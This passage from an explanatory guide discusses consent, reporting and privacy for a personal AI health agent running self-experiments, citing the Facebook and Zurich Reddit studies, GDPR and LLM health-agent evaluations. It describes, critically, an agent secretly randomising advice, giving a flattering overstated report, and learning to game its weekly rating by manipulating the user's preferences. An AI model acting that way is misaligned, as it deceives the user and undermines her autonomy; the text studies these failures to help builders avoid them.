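Mara might log her drinking for her doctor without wanting the log to influence the agent's suggestions for Friday night, so permission to record doesn't include permission to personalise. Permission to personalise doesn't include permission to experiment either. The agent had predicted that Mara would sleep 30 minutes more a night if she skipped coffee, yet the trial had her drink coffee on 18 workdays. If the prediction was right, she lost nine hours of sleep compared with skipping coffee throughout. She may think an answer is worth losing that sleep, but she has to know about the possible loss before she agrees to the trial.

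Mara's trial inconveniences her, but she gets the answer. If the agent also shares her results, strangers get most of the benefit and she takes on a privacy risk. Someone else might happily donate sleep data to research but not want personalised advice. OpenAI's separate settings for memory and for improving its models correspond roughly to personalising and sharing. Neither lets users choose whether the product may give them a weaker answer to see what happens.

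### Experiments that software runs by itself

Companies have long run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of something and compare the results. The company picks the versions, dates and measure in advance, so a reviewer could read the plan before the test starts. A bandit algorithm has no such plan, because it adjusts which version each user gets as the results come in.

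Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. They argue that the public controversy over experiments on platforms like Facebook had paid too little attention to the particular risks of autonomous experimentation, and that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to it. They are especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. To learn whether a back road is faster, a navigation app has to send some drivers down it, and those drivers may be late for work.

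The Belmont Report set out three ethical principles for American research in 1979, which can also guide experiments in a person's own life. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy. Beneficence means minimising the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. Each principle becomes harder to satisfy when software runs the experiments.

Respecting Mara's autonomy is difficult because nobody knows in advance which reminder a bandit algorithm will send her in week nine. An ordinary consent form describes what will happen, but she can only agree to a rule and a list of options. Risk is also harder to judge, because the effects of many small tests add up. If each of 20 independent tests has a 2% chance of causing a bad week, the chance of at least one bad week is 33%. Fairness is a concern because an algorithm that pools everyone's data may do most of its exploring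 on its first thousand users, who get worse advice so that later users can get better advice. This matters less when the agent learns from Mara alone, since she also benefits from what it learns.

### The Facebook and Reddit experiments

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones in their own posts.

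According to *Emotional Contagion*, a chapter in the social research textbook Bit by Bit, the outcry arose mainly because users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. The journal responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014), which acknowledged questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Users had arguably accepted personalisation, since Facebook already chose which posts they saw, but they had not agreed to let the company test whether it could change their mood.

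For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-generated comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which received 137 of the forum's awards for changing someone's view, or about one for every 13 comments. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others.

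Ho (2025) writes in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the forum's 3.8 million members learned of the experiment only after it had ended. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university had warned the principal investigator but at first stood by its approval of the study. It then promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish.

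The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had run persuasion experiments with the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The moderators therefore treated studying what members had already written as different from intervening in their conversations. Mara might likewise see a difference between an agent studying her sleep log and one experimenting with her coffee.

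Neither case shows how people feel about experimentation itself. Facebook tried to influence users' moods, and the Zurich study used bots with false identities. Many people would have objected to either practice even if it had applied to everyone and nobody had measured the result.

### Whether people object to the experiment or its contents

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people object to an experiment even when they accept both options it compares. It reports 16 online studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. One group of participants read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, another that he hangs it as a poster in every treatment room, and a third that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to find out which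 works better. Participants rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5. The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

Similar, mostly smaller gaps appeared for subjects such as genetic testing and retirement plans, but not for basic income. Healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, and the patients had no more say under a single policy than in an experiment. But in the four studies where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with under 1% of those who read about a single policy.

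Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment when they object to either of its options. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert alone is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The right comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the option they like less. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios and found almost no difference (3.48 for the experiment, 3.44 for the worse option). Each participant had rated only one option, so they had to pair ratings from different people. They also thought the checklist scenario was unfair, because the experiment is the only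 version in which the director knowingly withholds a reminder that might save lives.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, replied with a better test, in which 1,955 people each rated both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored below people's less favoured policy. Nearly a quarter of participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. But opinion was divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst of the three choices and 37% ranking it best. This design addresses the statistical objection but not the complaint about the checklist story.

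Replications have had mixed results. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition succeeded. They add that the variations changed several things at once, such as asking about several hospitals on six measures instead of one doctor's decision, which makes it hard to tell why the effect disappeared. Vogt, Heck and colleagues later surveyed 5,058 laypeople and clinicians for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below both options. People were most favourable to trials of COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, perhaps because everyone accepted that nobody yet knew what worked.

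Many people seem to dislike some experiments that compare options they accept, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the experiment is described. All these studies asked about decisions that one person makes for others. Vogt and colleagues report from separate work that the dislike shrinks but doesn't disappear when the description says that participants have consented. Mara's agent can ask for her consent and admit that it doesn't know which option is better. A talk summary on the website Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients much the same and then inviting them to help find out.

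Vogt and colleagues also argue that giving everyone an untested treatment is itself an experiment without consent, and that we learn little from it. This applies to most advice. If an agent tells a million people to give up afternoon coffee on a hunch, it exposes them to the consequences of any mistake and never learns whether it made one. The argument is a good reason to test advice, but it doesn't justify testing it secretly. When Mara asks what she should do, she takes the answer to be the agent's best guess for her. If the agent chose the answer at random and doesn't say so, it has misled her, even if both options were harmless.

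### Asking each time, once, or every few months

Vogt and colleagues note that asking each patient for consent can make a medical trial impractical, or unrepresentative because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. These are weak reasons for a personal agent not to ask, since it talks to Mara every day and the result only has to apply to her. The remaining question is how often it should ask.

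| | Consent to each experiment | Standing consent within limits | Consent that expires every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | A few minutes per test, so heavy if tests are frequent | One longer conversation | A short review four times a year |
| Understanding | Best, because the question is concrete | Weakest, because she agrees to tests nobody has thought of yet | Better, because she can look at recent examples |
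| Risk of altering the result | Highest, since she knows what is under test and when | Lower, since she knows only the kinds of test | Lower between reviews |
| Likely failure | She says yes without reading | Her life changes and the consent doesn't | She ignores the request to renew |

Asking Mara to consent to each experiment separately suits the coffee trial, which affects seven weeks of afternoons. But if every random draw for the reminders counted as an experiment, she would get a consent request each workday before a message that takes her two seconds to read. She could instead give standing consent to a list of reminder times, fixed wording and the agreed exploration budget.

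Standing consent goes out of date, however. If Mara becomes pregnant, she may no longer want any experiments with caffeine, but her agreement from January would still cover them. If a change comes at a random moment, consent that lasts a year stays in force for another six months on average, compared with six weeks for consent that lasts three months. The agent should also ask again when it learns of such a change. If Mara doesn't answer a renewal request, the experiments should stop, since she may just be busy.

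Telling Mara about an experiment can change its result, but usually less than the agent's builders might fear. Suppose skipping coffee adds 30 minutes to her sleep, and she sleeps 10 minutes longer every night because she knows the agent is studying her. Her averages with and without coffee both rise by 10 minutes, so the difference is still 30. If she sleeps 10 minutes longer only on nights without coffee, because she expects to, the measured difference is 40. That bias comes from knowing each day's condition, so telling her only that a trial is running biases the result much less.

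With reminders, the agent can withhold more. It can tell Mara that it will vary the time between 11:30 and 13:00, without saying which time it currently predicts will work better, and show her the full record afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining an experiment at the end if disclosing it in advance might distort it. A personal agent should do this only if the person has agreed beforehand to the kind of information it will withhold, because an explanation afterwards comes too late for them to refuse.

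### A consent record for the coffee test

The record should be short enough for Mara to read in two minutes, and in words she would use herself.

| Item | What Mara agrees to |
|---|---|
| Question | Do I sleep longer on workdays when I skip my 15:30 coffee? |
| What happens | For 36 workdays, the agent tells me each morning whether to have coffee or water that afternoon. A random draw decides, with one day of each in every pair. |
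| Predictions | The agent expects 30 more minutes of sleep without coffee. I expect 10. |
| Chance of a clear answer | About one in three, if the real effect is 30 minutes. |
| Possible harm | Shorter sleep after coffee. Tiredness or a headache without it. |
| Alternatives | Give up the coffee now, or keep it, with no test. |
| Data | Minutes asleep, my alertness at ten, and whether I had coffee. Nothing about anyone else. |
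| Permissions | Record: yes. Personalise: yes, once I have seen the result. Vary advice: for this test only. Use for other people: no. |
| What the agent holds back | The next day's instruction, and the running averages until the end. I can ask for the averages at any time, and the agent will note that I did. |
| Stopping | I can stop with one tap and give no reason. The agent stops if my average alertness over ten workdays falls more than a point below its level before the test. |
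| End | After 36 workdays. Extending the test or starting another needs a new agreement. |

A builder will be most tempted to leave out the entry on the chance of a clear answer, because it makes the test look less worthwhile. It may persuade Mara not to run the test, which is a reasonable decision. Before she agrees, the agent could ask what she would do if she were exhausted and the draw assigned her coffee. If she thinks she would have to drink it, she hasn't understood that she can refuse, and the agent should explain this again.

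### People who never agreed

Mara drinks her coffee with a colleague, and on Thursdays with a friend. She can bring her water along, so the test hardly affects either companion. If she shares a bed, an experiment with her bedtime would affect her partner more. Suppose Mara gains 20 minutes of sleep by going to bed earlier, but her partner loses 25 because her alarm also goes off earlier. An agent that counts only Mara's sleep would report a success, although they sleep five minutes less in total.

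A workable rule is that the agent may randomise only what Mara could fairly decide without asking anyone. She can skip a drink without anyone's permission. Moving the alarm affects her partner, so the agent should ask her to talk to him first and drop the test if he objects. It should never randomise the tone of messages it writes to her colleagues on her behalf to see which gets faster replies. Like the Reddit users, the colleagues would be subjects in an experiment run by someone they had no dealings with.

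Recording raises a similar problem even when nothing in the other person's life changes. If Mara's phone records noise at night, it also picks up her partner's snoring, and a note such as "slept badly, argued with Tom" is information about Tom. Mara can give permission only for data about herself. The agent can often store just what it needs, such as "disturbed night", and discard the sound.

### What the law requires

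Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must express it through a statement or a clear action, so a pre-ticked box isn't enough. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove that it has consent, must ask in plain language and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Recital 43, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, presumes that consent isn't freely given if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where appropriate. That favours a separate switch for each of the four permissions.

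Sleep readings very probably count as health data once an agent uses them to draw conclusions about Mara's health. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using health data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer product the obvious exception is explicit consent. The user model also counts as profiling under Article 4, which covers automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health, preferences or behaviour. The GDPR allows profiling if the organisation has a legal basis for it and tells people about it.

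Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of credit would meet that threshold, while advice about coffee falls well below it. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result. A system can still fall under the rule when a person nominally makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, so builders should check which version is in force.

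None of these provisions mentions randomised advice. The GDPR regulates what happens to Mara's data, and a company could argue that trying out different reminders is part of personalising them. She could reply that consent must be specific, and that learning from weaker options is a different purpose from giving her the best one. The text doesn't settle this. The GDPR also treats later use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, if suitable safeguards are in place, and Recital 159 includes privately funded research. A company still needs a legal ground for using health data this way, but calling the work "research" may give it more freedom.

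Article 2 of the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so Mara can write about her partner's snoring in her own diary. According to Recital 18, the exemption doesn't extend to a company that provides the means of processing, so the GDPR still applies to the agent's maker if the recording is on its servers.

American rules on research with human subjects leave a larger gap. The main one, the Common Rule, covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. Universities commonly have an ethics board to apply it, but it usually doesn't cover a private company that pays for its own tests, as Facebook did in 2012. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI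 Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that regulators should update the definition of experimentation to include digital testing of this kind, because much current regulation leaves AI safety to the individuals who are its subjects.

Even at a university, Mara's trial might not count as research. The Common Rule defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and her trial is meant to answer a question about one person. If the same university pooled a thousand such trials to publish the average effect of coffee, the work would fit the definition. Different rules may therefore apply if Mara allows her results to be used for other people, so the agent should ask for her permission before the trial starts.

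## Reporting what was found

Mara has finished her 36 workdays. Under her consent record, the agent may use the result to personalise its advice only once she has seen it. It could send her this:

> Great news! Skipping coffee gives you 40 extra minutes of sleep a night, and the result is statistically significant. That's over three hours a week. I've updated your plan and will remind you every day.

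Each number here matches her data, but it is a bad report. A report should state the question, what the test compared, the size of the effect, its uncertainty, what else could explain it, and what the agent will change as a result. This one covers only the size and the change, and gets both wrong. Forty minutes is probably too high, and the agent has changed her plan before she could refuse. A better version would be:

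> You will probably sleep a little longer on workdays if you skip your 15:30 coffee. The best estimate is about 20 minutes more a night, but it could be anything from 3 minutes less to 44 minutes more. There is roughly a 7 in 10 chance that you would gain more than 15 minutes, the least you said would be worth it, and about a 4% chance that you would gain nothing or lose sleep. The test compared 18 workdays with coffee and 18 with water, in random order. You averaged 6 h 35 min of sleep after coffee and 7 h 15 min without it. The estimate is lower than that 40-minute difference because other people gain only about 10 minutes on average and short tests often exaggerate effects. You also knew which days you had coffee, so your expectations may have affected the result. Your morning alertness stayed within the limit you set. You predicted 10 minutes and the agent predicted 30. It will now use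 20. It hasn't set up any reminders. Would you like some, or would you rather keep the coffee?

This takes about a minute to read, and the answer comes first in case Mara reads no further. The agent might add that she won't notice the effect from one night to the next, because otherwise she might dismiss the result after one bad night.

### Why there are two estimates

The 40 minutes is the effect observed in Mara's trial. Its 95% interval, 1 to 79 minutes, comes from a method whose intervals contain the true effect in 95% of trials. The 21 minutes is the effect she should expect in future, given her own nights and other people's results. Its interval, −3 to 44 minutes, has a 95% chance of containing the true effect if the agent's assumptions about other people are right.

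Both figures are correct, but they can look contradictory. The first interval excludes zero and the second includes it, so one report could call the effect significant while another said it wasn't. Yet the pooled figures give a 96% chance that the effect is positive. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, and here about 4% lies below zero, so the interval extends slightly below zero. If the agent printed a 90% interval instead, it would run from 1 to 41 minutes and exclude zero, although the effect of Mara's coffee would be the same.

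The agent should report the pooled estimate first, because Mara is deciding about future afternoons, and then her own result, so that she can see how far the agent adjusted it. If the people in the pool are a poor match for her, the agent should report her own result first. It should choose the order before it sees her result, because otherwise it could lead with whichever number makes its earlier advice look better.

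### False discoveries

Mara's test had one question, and she agreed to it in advance. But an agent with access to her whole log could also look for effects of lunch, screen time, exercise and anything else she records. Suppose it tests 20 unrelated habits that have no effect on her sleep, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each. The chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

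Such an agent would have something to report roughly two-thirds of the time, and it could word its report as carefully as the good example above.

The problem remains if some of the effects are real. Suppose two of the 20 habits each change her sleep by 30 minutes, and the agent has as much data on each habit as it had on coffee. It has about a 32% chance of detecting each real effect. On average, it will report 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 real effects and 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 false ones, so more than half of what it reports will be wrong.

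The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) compared six measures of sleep and so required a p-value below 0.008 for each, instead of 0.05. With 20 tests, the threshold would be 0.0025, and Mara would need 120 nights per arm instead of 63 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a 30-minute effect.

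The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those the agent reports. The agent sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

where $k$ is the position in the list and $q$ is the share of false findings Mara will tolerate. It reports that finding and all those before it. With 20 tests and $q$ = 10%, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.008 and 0.03, and no later one passes, the agent reports the first two. Bonferroni would allow only the first.

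A personal agent can do better by using the log only to suggest a hypothesis, writing down that hypothesis and the outcome it will measure, and then testing them on new nights, as Mara's agent did with coffee. The new test has a 5% risk of a false alarm no matter how many habits the agent scanned, because it excludes the nights that suggested the hypothesis. If the agent mentions a pattern from the log, it should say how many habits it checked: "Of 20 habits, this one had the strongest link with short sleep. Chance alone often produces a link this strong."

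### Looking at the results early

Mara can ask for her running averages at any time, which is harmless unless the trial then stops because they look good. Five chances to stop this way would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and testing after each of the 18 pairs of nights would raise it to about 24%.

A confidence sequence allows for this. It is a series of intervals, one for each time Mara might look, constructed so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. She can then stop whenever she likes. If the differences between paired nights are independent and normally distributed, with a known standard deviation $s$, one such sequence is

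$$\bar{d}_n \pm \frac{s}{n}\sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\ln\frac{n+\rho}{\rho\,\alpha^2}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_n$ is the average difference after $n$ pairs, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and $\rho$ is a constant fixed in advance that determines when the sequence is most precise. With $s$ = 85 minutes and $\rho$ = 2, the margin after one pair is more than six hours. After 18 pairs it is 61 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for a single planned test. Mara's 40-minute difference would no longer be significant, and she would need about two and a half times as many nights to reduce the margin to 39 minutes.

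Builders should be careful about borrowing methods from trials with many people. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) reports simulations in which the methods recommended for those trials gave invalid confidence sequences for single-person trials. The paper's proposed method was valid in the simulations, but the paper leaves applying it in a clinical trial for later work.

The pooled estimate is less sensitive to peeking. If the agent's assumptions are right, about 96% of the people it gives a 96% chance of a positive effect have one, however often they looked. This no longer holds if the agent has the average or the spread wrong.

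### How well language models analyse personal data

All this assumes that the agent does the analysis correctly. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests a research system from Google that divides health questions among three specialised agents. One of them, the data science agent, turns a vague question such as "Am I getting more fit recently?" into an analysis plan and then into code. The researchers scored the plans with a second language model, which they had checked against human experts, and evaluated the code with 173 tests written by data scientists.

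| Measure | Data science agent | Base model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for the analysis plan | 75.6% | 53.7% |
| Score for checking that there was enough data | 66.5% | 5.3% |
| Code tests passed at the first attempt | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Data-handling errors in the code | 11.0% | 25.4% |
| Logic errors in the code | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The base model chose statistical tests fairly well, scoring 81.3%, and the specialised agent did no better. But the base model almost never checked whether the data could support an answer, and a model like that could easily give Mara a confident report based on six nights of data. Even the specialised agent lost a third of the marks for this check.

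Allowing the agent up to five attempts raised its pass rate only to 79.0%. It retried only when the code failed to run, so retries could not fix code that ran but gave the wrong number. The coding test also started from highly rated plans that people had rewritten as exact specifications, so an agent working from its own plans would probably do worse.

*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models on a health agent that people can run on their own hardware. In the analysis task, a model had to report a number that came from a real query or calculation and was within 2% of the correct one, or within 0.5 if that was larger. Success rates ranged from 0 to 94%. Seventeen models never stated a number without a query to support it, but the smallest model stated unsupported numbers 47% of the time.

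The models were much worse at explaining what the numbers meant. In another task, they had to judge people's fatigue, readiness and stress from wearable data alone, and a language model compared their answers with what the people had reported. The best of the 22 models scored 46%. Gemini-3.5-flash, which had led the analysis task with 94%, scored 14.6%. The exact ranking isn't reliable because there were only 16 participants.

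Mistakes also add up over a conversation. In five-turn sessions, Gemini-3.5-flash completed 98% of the individual turns, but only 37% of its sessions were flawless. The standard for a flawless session was stricter, since it also counted sending a request to the wrong part of the system as a mistake. The model with the highest rate of flawless sessions, 44%, had stated numbers that were not backed by a query in 26% of the analysis tasks.

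HiMe compares every number in an outgoing message with the query that produced it, and lets the user see the evidence. Other builders should do the same, but this check wouldn't have stopped the bad report about Mara's coffee, because the difference in her data really is 40 minutes. A safer design would use fixed, tested code to calculate the estimates and intervals, and leave only the wording to the language model.

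Both evaluations mostly used small or fast models, so larger ones may do better. Neither tested whether a model can report a single-person trial and describe its uncertainty honestly, as Mara needs. Nine people used HiMe for two months and gave it average ratings of 4.0 to 4.7 out of 5, but their ratings don't measure whether its reports were right.

### How feedback affects the person

A report can change how Mara feels even if it is inaccurate. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that showed a false sleep score when they got up. By evening, those given a bad score felt less alert than those given a good one. The standardised difference was 0.79, more than twice Flourish's effect on positive emotion. The bad-score group also felt sleepier, but the groups did not differ significantly on a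 test of vigilance.

Some evidence suggests that false feedback can affect performance too. *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning* (2014) describes experiments with 164 people, some of whom were told they had spent 28.7% or 16.2% of the night in REM sleep. These invented figures predicted scores on two of four cognitive tests, while people's own ratings of their sleep did not. *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* reports differences in brain activity as well. Slow-wave activity while awake rose after people had only five hours to sleep, but rose less if they believed they had had eight. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers called for studies with outcomes defined in advance.

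Robson and colleagues found no such effect on sleep itself when they emailed healthy sleepers a false score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score had no detectable effect on how agitated they felt at bedtime or on the sleep they recorded over the following week. But the study gave participants only one score and didn't recruit people who wanted to improve their sleep, whereas Mara sees a score every morning and is trying to raise it.

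In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. After the first week, some saw accurate step counts and others saw counts that were 40% too low or 40% too high. People whose counts were too low ate less healthily and reported worse self-esteem and mental health than those who saw accurate counts, although they walked no less. People whose counts were too high showed no clear benefit.

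Zahrt and colleagues also found that blood pressure and heart rate rose in the group shown deflated counts, relative to the group shown accurate ones. However, the accurate group may have been unusual, since its blood pressure fell while that of every other group rose slightly, including the group shown inflated counts. The researchers also tested many measures without adjusting for multiple comparisons, which further weakens the evidence, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

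Accurate feedback can help if someone explains it. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023) randomised 113 people with insomnia symptoms into two groups. One group saw their sleep data and learned why it might differ from their own impressions, while the other received general sleep education. After five weeks, insomnia was less severe in the feedback group, with a standardised difference of 0.51, but anxiety and depression were about the same in both groups. The feedback group's main session was also about twice as long, which may account for some of the benefit.

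Feedback can also change the outcome that the agent is trying to measure. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, one group slept longer after receiving messages about their sleep, but there was no evidence of an effect in another group, whose sleep habits were already fairly healthy. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback* (Kedoin, Itoh and colleagues, 2026) tested daily messages written by GPT-4o on 25 high school footballers. Sleep efficiency improved by 2 percentage points more than in a group that received general tips (95% interval 0.5 to 4), but total sleep did not differ detectably.

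Kedoin and colleagues also show how to report a weak result. They call the difference hypothesis-generating, disclose that they registered the trial only after it had ended, and warn readers not to treat the result as establishing effectiveness. Mara's agent could describe a small, uncertain improvement in the same way.

These studies suggest a few precautions for Mara's trial. The agent should collect her alertness rating at ten before it shows her the night's sleep, because seeing it may influence the rating. It should also hide nightly scores until the trial ends, unless she asks for them. Afterwards, it should consider that telling her coffee shortens her sleep by 20 minutes could make her feel more tired on Fridays, after the coffee with her friend. Nobody has tested this for coffee, but the false-feedback studies make it plausible, which is another reason to state the uncertainty clearly.

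### Null results

Suppose Mara had slept only 5 minutes longer on nights without coffee. The interval would run from −34 to 44 minutes, and "coffee doesn't affect your sleep" would be the wrong conclusion. Many TummyTrials participants made the same mistake about their foods. A better report would read: "This test didn't show whether coffee affects your sleep. A loss of an hour a night is unlikely, but a loss of half an hour is still possible."

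Showing that an effect is too small to matter takes far more data. If Mara's average were the same with and without coffee, the agent would need about 123 nights per arm, almost a year of workdays in total, to narrow the margin to the 15 minutes she cares about.

The agent should report inconclusive tests as prominently as successful ones. If it mentions only the successes, Mara will overestimate both how much her habits matter and how good the agent is at finding the ones that matter. The agent can prevent this by listing every test it has started, including those she abandoned, along with the results.

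### Unwelcome findings and the right not to be told

Some findings are clear but unwelcome. Mara might learn that she sleeps worse on nights when her partner stays over, or that she gave up coffee for months without any benefit. The second finding would also reflect badly on the agent, which suggested the change. The agent should report both in the same format, with the same order and the same amount of detail on uncertainty. It shouldn't keep bringing up a finding after telling Mara once.

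Mara may also prefer not to know. In medicine, patients can generally decline information about themselves, such as the result of a genetic test. But an agent's offer to share a result can give it away. If the agent asks "Do you want to know what I found about your partner?", Mara can guess the answer. It therefore has to ask before it runs the analysis, and her choice has to cover every possible result. If it reported only good news, she would soon learn that silence meant bad news.

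The easiest way to respect her choice not to hear the result is not to run the analysis. If the agent already has the finding, it shouldn't use it in its advice unless she has agreed. Otherwise it might start suggesting that she spend Tuesdays alone, for a reason she can't see or dispute. She should be able to change her mind later and ask for the result.

Danger is the main exception, and Mara and the agent should agree in advance on what that exception covers. If her watch records signs that she repeatedly stops breathing in her sleep, she could be at risk, and so could other people if she drives while exhausted. The agent should tell her what the watch recorded, say that a watch can't diagnose the cause, and suggest that she see a doctor.

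## Keeping the agent from learning to manipulate the user

Mara's agent can report every result honestly and still learn to influence her in ways she wouldn't accept. Suppose its reward is her rating, each Sunday, of how well that week's advice worked for her. The agent can raise the rating by helping her sleep. It can also raise it by asking right after a good night, by talking her into a target she already meets, such as six hours a night, or by making her care less about sleep, so that she is happy with whatever she gets. Training on the rating alone doesn't favour helping her over these other methods, so the agent will tend towards whatever works most easily, even if nobody planned it.

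### Whether manipulation requires intent

If manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, then whether a message manipulates depends mainly on how it works. The message about her father's heart attack manipulates Mara because it works through fear, even if she sleeps better afterwards. Many people would add that intent matters. A salesman who flatters a customer to sell her a coat manipulates her, but a friend whose sincere compliment leads her to buy it does not.

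Intent is hard to apply to a trained agent, because its developers may never have wanted the frightening message and nobody can say with confidence what the agent wanted, if anything. Technical definitions therefore tend to use incentive instead. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive to control a person's preferences if being able to set them directly would change the best score the agent could get.

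*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader test, comparing how a person's preferences develop with the agent and how they would develop if the agent did nothing. Any difference counts as influence, even if it is a side effect. For example, an agent rewarded only for acting at random would gain no reward from changing people's preferences, but its actions could still change them.

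The broader test helps to find influence but doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A cooking teacher who gives Mara a taste for lentils influences her, and so does an agent that frightens her. A builder could use the test to find cases worth reviewing, then ask whether Mara knew what the agent was trying to do and whether it also told her the inconvenient facts. Neither question requires establishing what the agent intended.

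### When the agent can change what the user wants

Suppose Mara also asks her agent for help with dinner. She could learn to cook, order in, or keep making her usual pasta, which she will do if the agent doesn't intervene. The table shows how she would rate each option out of ten with her current values, and with the values she would have if the agent persuaded her to prize convenience.

| Dinner | By her present values | If she prizes convenience |
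|---|---|---|
| Learning to cook | 6 | 2 |
| Ordering in | 3 | 9 |
| The usual pasta | 5 | 5 |

An agent that maximises later ratings can teach her to cook and get a 6, or persuade her first, order in and get a 9. It therefore persuades her. The apparent gain of three points has two parts:

$$9 - 6 = (3 - 6) + (9 - 3)$$

By her present values, her dinners are three points worse than if she had learned to cook. The change in her values then adds six points. Her rating doesn't show any of this, because she is honest and correct about the food.

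Carroll and colleagues built a model for situations like this one. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed function $R$ scores the step. They replace the fixed function with a family of functions $R_\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they judge a result, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

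$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same dinner can now get two different scores, so the designer has to decide which $\theta$ does the scoring. A natural choice is to score each dinner by Mara's values on that evening and add up the results over $H$ evenings:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose the persuasion takes one evening, on which Mara orders in and still rates the meal 3. The total is then $3 + 9(H-1)$, compared with $6H$ for cooking. The totals are equal after two evenings, and persuasion has the higher total from the third. After 30 evenings, the totals are 264 for persuasion and 180 for cooking.

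Carroll and colleagues argue that calling the persuaded Mara better off because 9 is more than 6 assumes that her ratings before and after the change are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting Mara use more extreme ratings to protect her current preferences wouldn't help. She could rate ordering in at −1,000 to stop the agent, but after the change she could rate it at +1,000.

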